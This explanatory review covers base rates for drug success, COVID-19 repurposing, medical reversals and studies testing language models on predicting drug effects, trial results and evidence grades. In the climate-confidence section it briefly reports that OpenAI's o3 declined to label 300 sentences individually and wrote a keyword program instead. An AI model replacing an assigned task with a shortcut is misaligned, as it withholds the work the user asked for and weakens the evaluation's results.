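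The source of funding also seems to matter. The review cites an earlier analysis of published trials, in which 56% of publicly or charitably funded trials favoured the new treatment, compared with 74% of commercially funded ones. Companies might pick more promising treatments, compare them with weaker alternatives or leave more of their disappointing results unpublished, but the percentages don't show which of these explain the difference. The review itself covers less than 1% of all randomised trials and no commercially funded ones.

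### From first human trial to approval

Drug developers usually count from an earlier point, when a drug first enters human trials. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, put the share of clinical programmes that eventually win approval at about 10%. That figure is rounded, and the rate varies. *Need for NAMs* (2026) gathered 60 estimates of the failure rate from 25 publications, for drugs that entered trials from 1963 onward. Each estimate covered between 58 and 21,143 drugs.

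The 10% figure is probably the closest medicine has to an estimate of how often plausible mechanisms survive testing. Companies rarely pay for human trials without an account of how the drug should work and some supporting laboratory results, so nearly all of the 90% of drugs that failed also had a plausible mechanism.

However, a drug can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its mechanism. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, sorted the recorded reasons for stopping 434 large cancer trials early. The reasons included a lack of efficacy in only 68 trials (16%) and safety in 36 (8%). Another 122 (28%) had trouble recruiting patients, and 72 (17%) stopped for administrative, business or funding reasons. These percentages suggest that some good mechanisms are among the failures, but they can't be used to correct the 10%, because many drugs fail in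 trials that run to the end. Errors also occur in the other direction, because regulators sometimes approve a drug on a surrogate outcome, as the FDA did with aducanumab.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) describes an analysis of about 60 molecules in clinical development that were designed with the help of AI. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety and how the body handles a drug, 80 to 90% succeeded, well above the historical average. In phase 2, which tests whether the drug helps patients, about 40% succeeded, close to the historical average. The sample is small, but it looks as though AI has helped chemists make molecules that pass phase 1 without yet helping them much to choose mechanisms that matter for the disease.

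Human genetics helps with that choice. Some people are born with variants that make the protein a drug targets more or less active. If those people also get the disease more or less often, that is evidence from humans that changing the protein affects the disease. Minikel and colleagues found that drug mechanisms with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. If a tenth of programmes have such support and the overall success rate is 10%, then about 22% of the supported programmes succeed, compared with about 9% of the others. Genetic support is among the best early signs, but on these assumptions nearly four out of five programmes that have it still fail.

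### Drugs repurposed for COVID-19

In 2020 researchers tried hundreds of existing drugs against COVID-19, often because of a laboratory result or a reasonable account of how the drug might interfere with the virus. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* (Maziarz and Stencel, 2022) reports that the main US trial registry listed 2,302 randomised trials for the disease by late December 2020. Of these, 168 tested hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. A few repurposed drugs saved lives, notably the steroid dexamethasone, but most of the candidates failed.

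Hydroxychloroquine at first looked like a promising treatment for COVID-19. A small, non-randomised French study reported that it cleared the virus, and a small randomised trial in Wuhan also favoured it. Both had serious flaws. The French researchers reported results from day 6 instead of the planned day 10, and left out six treated patients, including three who had moved to intensive care and one who had died. The Wuhan team stopped early and reported only one of the planned doses. Larger and better trials then found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew the drug's emergency authorisation.

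Maziarz and Stencel argue that even flawless trials would have produced false hopes because there were so many of them. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if a difference that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. If none of the drugs in 2,000 trials worked, about 100 trials would still reach significance. Most trials use a test that can come out in either direction, so about half of these would make the drug look harmful and around 50 would make it look effective. If hydroxychloroquine did nothing, its 168 trials would still produce about four apparent successes.

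How much a positive trial is worth therefore depends on the base rate, the share of tested treatments that really work. Here is the calculation for 1,000 trials, each with an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring one that doesn't:

| | 3% of drugs work | 50% of drugs work |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that work | 30 | 500 |
| Correct positive results | 24 | 400 |
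| Drugs that do nothing | 970 | 500 |
| False positive results | 24 | 12 or 13 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 50% | 97% |

The trials are equally good in both columns. A single positive trial of an existing drug chosen in an emergency may leave no more than a 50% chance that the drug works, while the same result is nearly conclusive for a treatment that experts already gave a 50% chance. The 3% base rate is the highest that Maziarz and Stencel assumed in their main comparison, and the lowest was 0.025%. Trial counts don't show how many of the drugs worked, so the pandemic is better evidence about false positives than about the exact failure rate of repurposing.

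Maziarz and Stencel also use the case to defend EBM+, the programme for assessing mechanisms alongside trials. Later laboratory work counted strongly against hydroxychloroquine, and they think officials could have recognised the positive trials as spurious sooner if they had given that work more weight. In their view, laboratory evidence that a drug can't work is more reliable than laboratory evidence that it does. Similarly, when results are applied to new patients, evidence about mechanisms is better for showing that the results might not hold than for showing that they will. But Maziarz and Stencel wrote after large trials had settled the question, when it was easy to see which laboratory results to believe.

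### Medical reversals

Some plausible treatments become routine before anyone tests them properly. A medical reversal happens when later, better trials show that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or is worse. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) listed 396 reversals in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, which covered the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017.

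Many of these practices had sensible explanations:

- Machines can compress the chest of a patient in cardiac arrest more steadily than a tired paramedic. In a trial of one such machine, 3.1% of patients left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% after compressions by hand.
- Delivering chemotherapy straight into the liver's artery should give tumours there a higher dose. Patients lived for a median of 14.7 months, compared with 14.8 months when the drugs went into a vein.
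- A device that tracks exercise should help people to lose weight. After two years, people in a weight-loss programme who wore one had lost 3.5 kg, and those without one had lost 5.9 kg.

The list is strong evidence that plausible practices fail in every part of medicine. It is tempting to go further and treat it as a failure rate, especially since the 396 reversals make up 13% of the randomised trials in the three journals. But most of the other 87% were not tests of established practices that passed. The largest group tested new practices, which can't be reversals whatever the result. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, and the two studies together show how much the denominator matters:

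| | Three general journals | Cancer journals |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 3,017 | 1,542 |
| Trials of new practices | 1,373 | 1,047 |
| Trials of established practices | 1,644 | 495 |
| Reversals | 396 | 64 |
| Reversals as a share of all trials | 13% | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of trials of established practices | 24% | 13% |

Even the figure in the bottom row is not the share of established practices that don't work. Researchers are more likely to run a trial of an established practice if they already doubt it, and editors of leading journals may prefer results that overturn standard care. Both would push the figure up. The figure also leaves out practices that nobody has tested in a randomised trial, and nobody knows how many of those would fail.

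The list also counts trials, so a practice can appear more than once. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail are about the same operation, coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart. Not all of the practices were originally based on mechanisms. For example, compression stockings for preventing blood clots became widespread after a trial published in 2000, and the reversal came from a later trial in stroke patients.

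Some entries would not count as "failed" under the labels in the previous section. One listed trial offered women yearly mammograms from about age 40. Their death rate from breast cancer was 0.83 times that of the comparison group (interval 0.66 to 1.04). The data are compatible with no benefit and with a one-third reduction in deaths, so the result is "unsettled". Herrera-Perez and colleagues relied on each trial's authors to say whether the result was negative, and accept that others might classify some cases differently. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive for 28%, and the rest had no review.

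### Language models predicting what drugs do to cells

A model that can explain mechanisms might also be able to use them to make predictions. Cell biology is a convenient place to check, because a single experiment can measure a drug's effects on thousands of genes. In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the names of a drug and a gene and asked whether the drug would change the gene's activity in a line of skin cancer cells. The standard prompt encouraged the models to reason step by step from biological knowledge. The test had 74,642 drug–gene pairs, and the gene had responded to the drug in 29.0% of them.

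Mistral 7B, a small model, predicted a response in 92.1% of the pairs for which it gave an answer. It could nearly always find some route from the drug to the gene, such as a shared pathway or a link to the same disease, and it treated any such route as evidence of an effect. Not all models had this bias; the larger of two Qwen3.5 models predicted a response in 26.8% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 mini in 17.3%.

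With the standard prompt, all six language models also predicted less accurately than a simple rule that ignores the drug. Such a rule can do well because some genes respond to almost every drug and others to almost none. For each gene, Yuan and colleagues calculated the share of 50 other drugs that changed its activity, as far as the data record it, and used that share as the prediction for every new drug. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case is scored above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The rule scored 0.990, while no language model with the standard prompt scored above 0.742.

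To test whether the models could predict the effects of particular drugs, Yuan and colleagues then scored them within each gene. This requires a model to distinguish the drugs that change a given gene from those that don't, so the gene's general responsiveness is no help. The simple rule scores exactly 0.5 by design. The models' scores ranged from 0.389 to 0.492.

Scores below 0.5 are probably a result of the scoring method, not a sign that the models did worse than guessing. Yuan and colleagues multiply a model's scores by the share of questions it answered, so a model that guesses on three-quarters of the questions and skips the rest gets about 0.375. Without this multiplication, all six models score between 0.50 and 0.55, which is still close to guessing.

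### Showing the model what related drugs did

Yuan and colleagues think the models failed because the standard prompt presents each pair on its own. Their alternative, called CORE, turns the question into a comparison:

1. It looks up the drug in a large database of biological relationships and finds other drugs with similar connections to genes.
2. It collects the measured effects of those drugs on the gene in question.
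3. It separates the drugs that changed the gene from those that did not, and gives each a weight according to its similarity to the new drug.
4. It shows the model the total weight on each side, with up to three of the most similar drugs from each.

For example, one question was about the cancer drug bestatin and the gene HSP90B1. Related drugs that had changed the gene, including ponatinib and cytarabine, had a total weight of 6.277, compared with 0.839 for those that had not. The weighted share of positive results was therefore 6.277 / (6.277 + 0.839), or 0.88. The prompt also includes the gene's general response rate and the connections between the drug and the gene in the database, with a warning that a short connection is not enough evidence of an effect.

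Mechanistic explanations usually leave out the negative cases. A model can connect bestatin to HSP90B1 through some pathway, but it can often connect the drugs that had no effect in the same way. Seeing those drugs makes it harder to mistake a plausible connection for an experimental result.

| Model | Predicted a response: standard prompt | Predicted a response: CORE | Within-gene score: standard prompt | Within-gene score: CORE |
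|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92.1% | 26.1% | 0.389 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.2% | 41.3% | 0.395 | 0.355 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 54.2% | 34.6% | 0.465 | 0.408 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 29.3% | 30.0% | 0.443 | 0.548 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.8% | 30.4% | 0.465 | 0.545 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.3% | 29.6% | 0.492 | 0.556 |

With CORE, four of the models moved much closer to the true rate of 29.0%, and the two Qwen3.5 models stayed near it. Overall accuracy improved for all six, with GPT-5.4 mini going from 75% to 97%. But most of that improvement could come from the gene's general response rate, which alone is enough to reach 98% accuracy. The gains within genes were modest, and two models got worse. Part of the gain also came from the models answering more of the questions. After correcting for that, GPT-5.4 mini improved only from about 0.55 to 0.56.

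Yuan and colleagues also made predictions from the same evidence without a language model, by adding up the weighted votes of related drugs and genes. This scored 0.574 within genes, better than any of the six models. With data on all 114 available drugs it reached 0.627, and in a separate set of experiments that silenced genes in leukaemia cells it reached 0.711. Most of the predictive performance seems to have come from the measured outcomes, and the models' reasoning added little. All six models are small or inexpensive, so the leading models of late 2026 might do better.

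### Hiding the drug from the model

Predicting the result of a clinical trial is closer to what patients care about. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked models to predict the difference in outcomes between the treated and comparison groups in trials from the US registry. The main test used 878 comparisons from 655 trials that posted results in 2023 or later. A typical question was how much higher the response rate would be with the treatment than with a placebo.

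A model can do well on such questions without knowing anything about the drug. Trials of a given disease tend to produce effects of a similar size, and treatments usually look better against a placebo than against another active drug. Koyun therefore asked every question twice, once with the full description of the trial and once with the names and descriptions of the treatments removed. Interventional skill is the share of the error that disappears when the model can see which treatment the trial tested:

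interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown ÷ mean squared error with it hidden)

A score of 0 means knowing the treatment made no difference, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest language model in the test, had 46% less error than a constant guess when the treatment was hidden and 57% less when it was shown. That left 54% and 43% of the constant guess's error, so the model's score was 1 − 43/54, or 0.20.

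| System | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Statistical model trained on earlier trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |

Random variation in trial results would limit even a perfect forecaster to about 0.82 on Sonnet 5's scale. So knowing the treatment did improve Sonnet 5's accuracy, but most of that accuracy came from the rest of the trial description. The two smaller models may not have improved at all. The model trained on earlier trials would have looked useful on an ordinary accuracy test, even though it did better without knowing the treatment.

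Koyun ran two further checks on Sonnet 5. In the first, Koyun swapped the treated and comparison groups in the prompt. A model that uses the comparison correctly should then predict the opposite effect. Sonnet 5 reversed the direction of its prediction in 86% of cases, compared with 7% for the statistical model. In the second check, Koyun replaced the real drug with an unrelated one, such as the allergy drug loratadine in trials for heart disease and diabetes. This made Sonnet 5's squared error nearly twice as large as giving it no drug name. Both results suggest that Sonnet 5 was using the drug's identity and not just responding to a longer prompt.

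The score of 0.20 probably understates what Sonnet 5 knows about treatments, because a trial's eligibility rules and outcome measures often reveal the drug even when its name is hidden. Haiku 4.5 guessed the hidden drug's class correctly 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, and named the exact drug 21% of the time. The predictions made with the treatment hidden therefore already included some knowledge about it.

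A more serious doubt is whether the models predicted the results or recalled them from their training data. Sonnet 5's training data run to January 2026, so they could include the results of any of the 878 comparisons. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, too early to include the results of 217 of them. On those 217, its interventional skill was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.10 on the others. The gap could mean that its apparent skill was recall, but it could also be chance, since the interval for the difference runs from −0.24 to 0.06.

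Fezzi's study of cancer trials shows that the worry is reasonable for newer models too. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, supplied the exact registry number for 43 to 69% of the trials from descriptions that omitted titles and registry numbers. Fezzi asked them to predict whether each trial would run to completion, not whether the drug worked. Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.90 on older trials and 0.72 on trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended.

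Memory may not explain the whole drop. Some of the later trials ended before Opus 5.5's training data did, so that data could have included their outcomes, while GPT-5.5's could not. If memory explained Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should have been largest on those trials, but it was smallest there. The safest course is to test a model only on results that appeared after its training data ended, but Koyun's benchmark doesn't yet have enough of those.

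### From a base rate to an estimate

Suppose an assistant gives a persuasive explanation of why a new drug, which is about to enter human trials, will work. How much should the explanation change a reader's estimate? Bayes' theorem gives the answer in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how often it turns up when the claim is true, divided by how often it turns up when the claim is false. If we count a drug as working when it wins approval, the 10% base rate means that 100 of 1,000 new drugs work and 900 fail. Assume, for illustration, that an assistant can produce a persuasive mechanism for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that fail. Then 90 working drugs and 540 failing ones have a persuasive mechanism, so a drug with one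 has a 90 in 630, or 14%, chance of working. In odds, the base rate of 1/9 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 1.5 gives 1/6.

If a more eloquent assistant can also produce a persuasive mechanism for 90% of the failures, the reader will see persuasive mechanisms for 90 drugs that work and 810 that fail. The chance that a drug with a persuasive mechanism works is then 90 out of 900, or 10% again. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the explanation is no evidence of whether the drug works. Making it more detailed or better written doesn't help if the assistant can do the same for drugs that fail.

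Mistral 7B came very close to this case in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. If the questions it skipped were typical, its reported accuracy implies that it predicted a response for about 91% of the pairs where the gene responded and about 92% of those where it did not. The chance that a gene will respond is 29% before asking the model, and it is still about 29% after Mistral 7B answers "yes". A "yes" from GPT-5.4 mini would raise the chance to about 86% by the same calculation, but its scores within genes suggest that it was mostly identifying responsive genes and had little information about the drug.

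Genetic support is better evidence because failed drugs have it less often. On the assumptions used earlier, its likelihood ratio is about 2.6, which raises a drug's chance of success from 10% to 22%. A mechanism can also have a higher ratio if it leads to a specific prediction that comes true and probably wouldn't have if the mechanism were wrong. An easy way to check an assistant's explanation of why a drug will work is to ask the assistant why the same drug will fail. If the second explanation is as convincing as the first, as it would be today for flecainide, the reader should go back to the base rate.

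Readers can also count a drug's mechanism twice. Nearly every drug that enters human trials already has a persuasive mechanism, so the 10% base rate already reflects it. Only evidence that sets a drug apart from others at the same stage should change the estimate. The estimate for an idea that hasn't reached human trials should start below 10%, because many candidates never reach them.

For a drug at the start of human trials, the label could read "mechanism only, never tested in patients; about 1 in 10 drugs at this stage are eventually approved". If the drug has animal or laboratory results, the description of its support changes, but the 1 in 10 stays the same because most drugs at this stage have such results. The label should name the group that the number comes from, since the number would be different if the drug had genetic support or had already passed phase 2. For most claims outside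 medicine, nobody has kept a record of how similar claims turned out, and it is more honest to leave the number out than to borrow one from drug development.

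## Testing whether a model can grade a claim from memory

The easiest way to label a claim is to ask a language model to grade the strength of its evidence from what the model learned in training. The largest test of this approach is *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, by Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh of RWTH Aachen University, who ran the experiments in June 2026. The models' grades were no better than guesses, but a simple classifier trained on their internal activations appeared to do much better. Both results depend heavily on where the test's reference grades came from.

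### The claims and their grades

Tayebi Arasteh compiled 45,134 short medical claims from six public sources. Four of the sources supplied 20,611 claims with some kind of grade, which the study converted to a four-level scale from high to very low.

| Source | Claims | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 19,870 | Rank on an automated risk-of-bias score |
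| Evidence Inference, findings of single trials | 19,670 | No grade |
| EBM-NLP, abstracts of trials | 4,853 | No grade |
| Medical reversals | 395 | "High" by default |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | Strength of the finding |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | Letter grade |

Trialstreamer's software estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Most trials score well, so a fixed cut-off would have put almost all of them in the same grade. The study therefore ranked the trials and graded the best quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low".

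The reversals come from the list by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. The corpus marks them as false, but they have the grade "high" because each practice appeared well supported before a trial overturned it. Evidence Inference adds matched pairs of true and false claims. If a trial found that vitamin A raised iron levels in the blood, one claim states that result and the other states the opposite.

### The prompt and the probe

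The study tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training and four had training in step-by-step reasoning. Each model had to rate the strength of evidence for a claim by answering with exactly one of the four grades. One version of the prompt gave no examples and another gave eight, two for each grade.

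The study also trained a probe for each model. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run each claim through the model and save the activations at the end of the claim, for every layer.
2. Use 14,425 graded claims to fit a weight for each of these numbers, so that the weighted sums give a probability for each grade.
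3. Choose the layer that works best on another 3,093 claims.
4. Measure accuracy on a final 3,093 claims that played no part in the earlier steps.

| Method | Claims given the right grade |
|---|---|
| Model's stated grade, no examples (median) | 22.2% |
| Model's stated grade, eight examples (median) | 21.8% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Probe (median) | 47.0% |
| Answering "low" every time | 48.5% |

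The figures for stated grades exclude models that gave nearly every claim the same grade or rarely gave a readable one. Six of the 22 models had one of these problems when given no examples.

The probe does much better than random guessing, but always answering "low" would have been more accurate than 18 of the 22 probes, because "low" was the correct grade for 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims. Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is so common, and the study relies mainly on AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier for drug–gene predictions.

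Suppose a probe estimates the probability that a claim's grade is "very low". It gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two claims that are very low, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that are not. Pairing each very-low claim with each of the other three makes six pairs. AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the very-low claim gets the higher number, with a tie counting as half. Here 0.7 is higher than all three of the other claims' numbers and 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is about 0.83. A probe that gave every claim the same number would tie on every pair and score 0.5.

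The study calculated this for each grade in turn and averaged the results. The median across models was 0.72, so the probes had learned something that the "always low" rule lacks. The stated grades had almost no relation to the correct ones. Their rank correlation was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, compared with 0.34 for the probes, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

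### What the probes had learned

A test set has a confound when a feature the test isn't meant to measure correlates with the right answer. Tayebi Arasteh ran several controls to check whether the probes relied on such a feature.

| Classifier and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on shuffled grades | 0.45 |
| Probe, ordinary test | 0.72 |
| Classifier using only the claim's words and letter sequences | 0.79 |
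| Probe, claims from a single source | 0.60 |
| Probe, medical topics absent from its training | 0.58 |
| Probe, a grading framework absent from its training | 0.52 |

The text classifier beat every probe without using a language model, and combining it with the activations made it worse by 5.6 points on average. The probes outperformed a classifier based on a claim's length, its hedging words and how common its vocabulary is, so they had learned more than these features. But nearly everything they had learned was available from the wording.

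A classifier can use a claim's wording to infer its source, and the source can help it predict the grade. A typical reversal is 130 words long, while a typical claim from the US Preventive Services Task Force is nine. None of the Trialstreamer claims has the grade "high", so a classifier that recognises Trialstreamer's style can rule that grade out. This matters more because the averaging gives the 77 high claims in the test as much weight as the 1,501 low ones. When all the claims came from one source, the AUROC fell to 0.60.

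Results on new topics ranged from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. The perfect score is suspect because that topic's claims divided neatly by source and grade. The probes also failed almost completely on a new grading framework. This may be partly because the three frameworks grade different things: a recommendation, a finding about a community programme, and a trial's rank for bias.

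Another control tested whether the probes were detecting truth rather than grade. In the full corpus, the direction in the activations that tracks grade also predicted whether a claim was true, with an AUROC of 0.84. On a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the AUROC fell to 0.50. The drop suggests that grade and truth are separate in the activations, but the balanced set confounds grade with source. Nearly all its low-grade claims came from Evidence Inference, and all its high-grade claims came from elsewhere. Classifiers could identify the grade almost perfectly, probably because they could identify the source. The control therefore shows only that a combined signal for source and grade is separate from truth.

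Probes worked best on the smallest model and worst on the reasoning models. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to surface wording, which a simple probe can pick up. In six models, changing the activations along the grade direction had no more effect on expressed certainty than changing them along a random direction.

### Flagging weakly supported claims

The study proposes using a probe outside the model to flag claims for a person to check. New probes trained for this purpose, to separate claims graded low or very low from the rest, had a median AUROC of 0.69 and a median accuracy of 70.6%.

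However, 72.9% of the test claims were low or very low, so flagging every claim would have been right more often. Forecasting 73% for every claim would give a Brier score of about 0.20 (0.73 × 0.27), and the probes did no better, at 0.2 to 0.3. The flag is more useful to a reviewer who can check only some of the claims, because more than 73% of the claims it ranks weakest are weak. A text classifier does about as well without access to the model's activations, so it would be the easier choice.

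### Whether the grades were fair

About 96% of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, and their text may not contain the information needed to grade them. For example, the claim that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones is graded "very low", but its text omits how the researchers assigned treatments and how many participants dropped out. To grade it, a model would have to recognise the trial, remember its methods, and guess how the trial ranked against nearly 20,000 others.

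The ranking also labels a quarter of the trials "very low", however good they are. Under GRADE, where randomised trials start at high, "moderate" is often a sensible grade for a single trial. In this test, that grade is wrong for three quarters of the trials. The models may well have been grading trials this way, since without examples they did better than the probes on moderate claims and about 40 points worse on low and very low ones.

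Other labels have different faults:

- The corpus converts both the Task Force's D and its I to "very low", although a D requires at least moderate certainty. Screening for genital herpes is one of the claims this affects.
- The claims from the Task Force name a service without saying that it works, so a model has to guess which statement it is grading.
- One reversal concerns lockable boxes for storing pesticides, which were supposed to prevent self-poisoning. The claim's text describes a trial in more than 50,000 households that found no benefit, and then calls the practice a reversal. Its label is "high" and "false". A model could answer "high" because the trial was good evidence against the boxes, or "very low" because there was so little reason to think they worked.

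The comparison also favours the probes, which learned the study's labels from 14,425 examples, while the models were given at most eight. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that better prompts or some training might narrow the gap. The study didn't test any leading commercial models or have people grade the same claims. Its results are good evidence that these 22 models can't reproduce these labels on request, but weak evidence that language models in general lack information about how well medical claims are supported.

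### Grades from climate and cancer experts

Models have done better on claims that experts graded one at a time. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) used sentences from IPCC reports, whose authors often print their confidence in brackets after a statement. The same three researchers had collected 8,094 of these sentences in *ClimateX* (2023). They removed the rating and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence.

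| System | Correct on 300 sentences |
|---|---|
| Three college-educated people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Small text classifier trained on other IPCC sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, did better than the three people but worse than the text classifier. Here too, some of the answers can be guessed from the wording. OpenAI's o3 declined to label 300 sentences one by one and eventually wrote a short program that looked for certain words, such as "suggest" for medium confidence. The program got 40.7% right. Most models were too confident, especially about statements that the experts had rated low or medium.

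Lacombe and colleagues conclude from the search result that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But IPCC reports are online, and a search could easily find the original sentence with its grade beside it. The result shows that models can look up a published grade, which is useful, but not that they can work one out from evidence.

Giving the models more time to reason didn't reliably improve their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% right with no reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with somewhat more and 41.7% with the maximum. With only 300 sentences, each figure could be off by five or six points, so the exact pattern is uncertain. On a second test, which used ratings of cancer hazards from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the same model got 66.9% right without reasoning and about 62% with it. The agency's ratings appear in widely available lists, so the model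 may have remembered many of them. Memory would work well for claims the agency has already graded, but it wouldn't help with new ones.

### Newer models and the kind of support

There is little evidence on models released in 2026, and most of it concerns related tasks. *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* compared how strongly models recommended treatments with the strength of recommendation in eye-care guidelines. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.88 and DeepSeek-V4 scored 0.74, over 114 answers. These scores are far higher than the near-zero correlations in medicine described above. But the strength of a recommendation also depends on the balance of benefits and harms, so a model could match it without knowing how certain the evidence is.

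*Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5* gives another hint that newer models can partly recognize when evidence is missing. The two models answered questions based on guidelines for spinal fractures. They showed more awareness of their limits when the guidelines listed too little evidence for a recommendation than when the guidelines provided evidence.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) covers more recent models and sorts its questions by GRADE certainty. Its criteria include whether an answer's wording fits the certainty in a published review. However, it tests AI agents on putting evidence together, which is a different skill from recalling a grade. There seem to be no published results on how well any leading model of late 2026 grades the certainty of evidence from memory.

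There also seems to be no published test that asks a model to name the kind of support behind a claim, such as a mechanism, a surrogate outcome or a trial that measured the outcome itself. *MedProbeBench* (2026) comes close, because it scores AI-written medical guidelines separately by type of knowledge. Baichuan-M2-Plus, a medical model, reached 51.1% on claims about mechanisms, while no system reached 30% on claims about treatment. But the benchmark's designers, not the models, sorted the claims by type. A system could describe a mechanism accurately and still present it as proof that a treatment works.

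### Stale grades and invented grades

A model can also give a grade that used to be right. In 2011, a Cochrane review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections said that large, well-run trials were needed. The 2019 version concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk of another infection, although the benefit may be small. A model that still calls the evidence insufficient is giving an outdated grade. Neither version said that trials had shown the antibiotics to be useless, so a model that claims this has made up its grade.

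Adding a date can make a stale grade accurate, as in "insufficient evidence as of 2011", but it can't correct an invented one. Checking for a newer version of the review will catch a stale grade, and claims whose reviews have recently changed need this check most. A model can invent a grade for any claim, including one that nobody has ever graded, in which case it should say that it doesn't know of a grade. To tell the two errors apart, a test has to record the old grade as well as the new one.

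Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built such a test from Cochrane reviews. They found 1,535 questions whose review had more than one version. The verdict had changed for 512 of them, which make up the MedChangeQA dataset. Eight models had to say from memory whether each claim was supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and they gave the outdated verdict for 32 to 41% of the questions.

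Vladika and colleagues interpret this as reliance on outdated knowledge, but there were only three possible answers, so random guessing would produce the outdated verdict 33% of the time. Answering "not enough information" every time would produce it 46% of the time. GPT-4o gave the outdated verdict 39% of the time, somewhat more often than guessing would, and Llama 3.3 gave it 32% of the time. The models also matched the current verdicts only a little more often than guessing would. Their errors on these questions could therefore be outdated answers, invented ones or a mixture. The training data give a better reason to expect outdated answers, because the text used to train one of the models, OLMo 2, is public and mentions older Cochrane reviews more often than newer ones.

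Offering more answer options makes errors easier to interpret. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 questions about recommendations that changed between versions of a guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible ones that appeared in neither version, and "I don't know".

| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither | No usable choice | Outdated share of wrong recommendations |
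|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 60% |

If a model picked at random among the three wrong recommendations, a third of its errors would be outdated recommendations. The share was well above a third for all four models, and highest for the two stronger ones. Better models may therefore make fewer errors overall, but with a larger share of them outdated. All four models are now old, and the questions concern recommendations, so the shares could differ for grades of evidence.

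Models are worse at dating a grade than at recalling the current one. When Guan and colleagues asked about the older guideline and named its year, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidelines. They also asked models to agree or disagree with a recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. An assistant should therefore take the date of a grade from a document rather than from memory.

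### When the new guideline is in the prompt

Even a model given evidence from a new guideline can miss part of what changed. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes to individual recommendations from 308 guideline updates. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked for an updated recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and included every important part of the revision.

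| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

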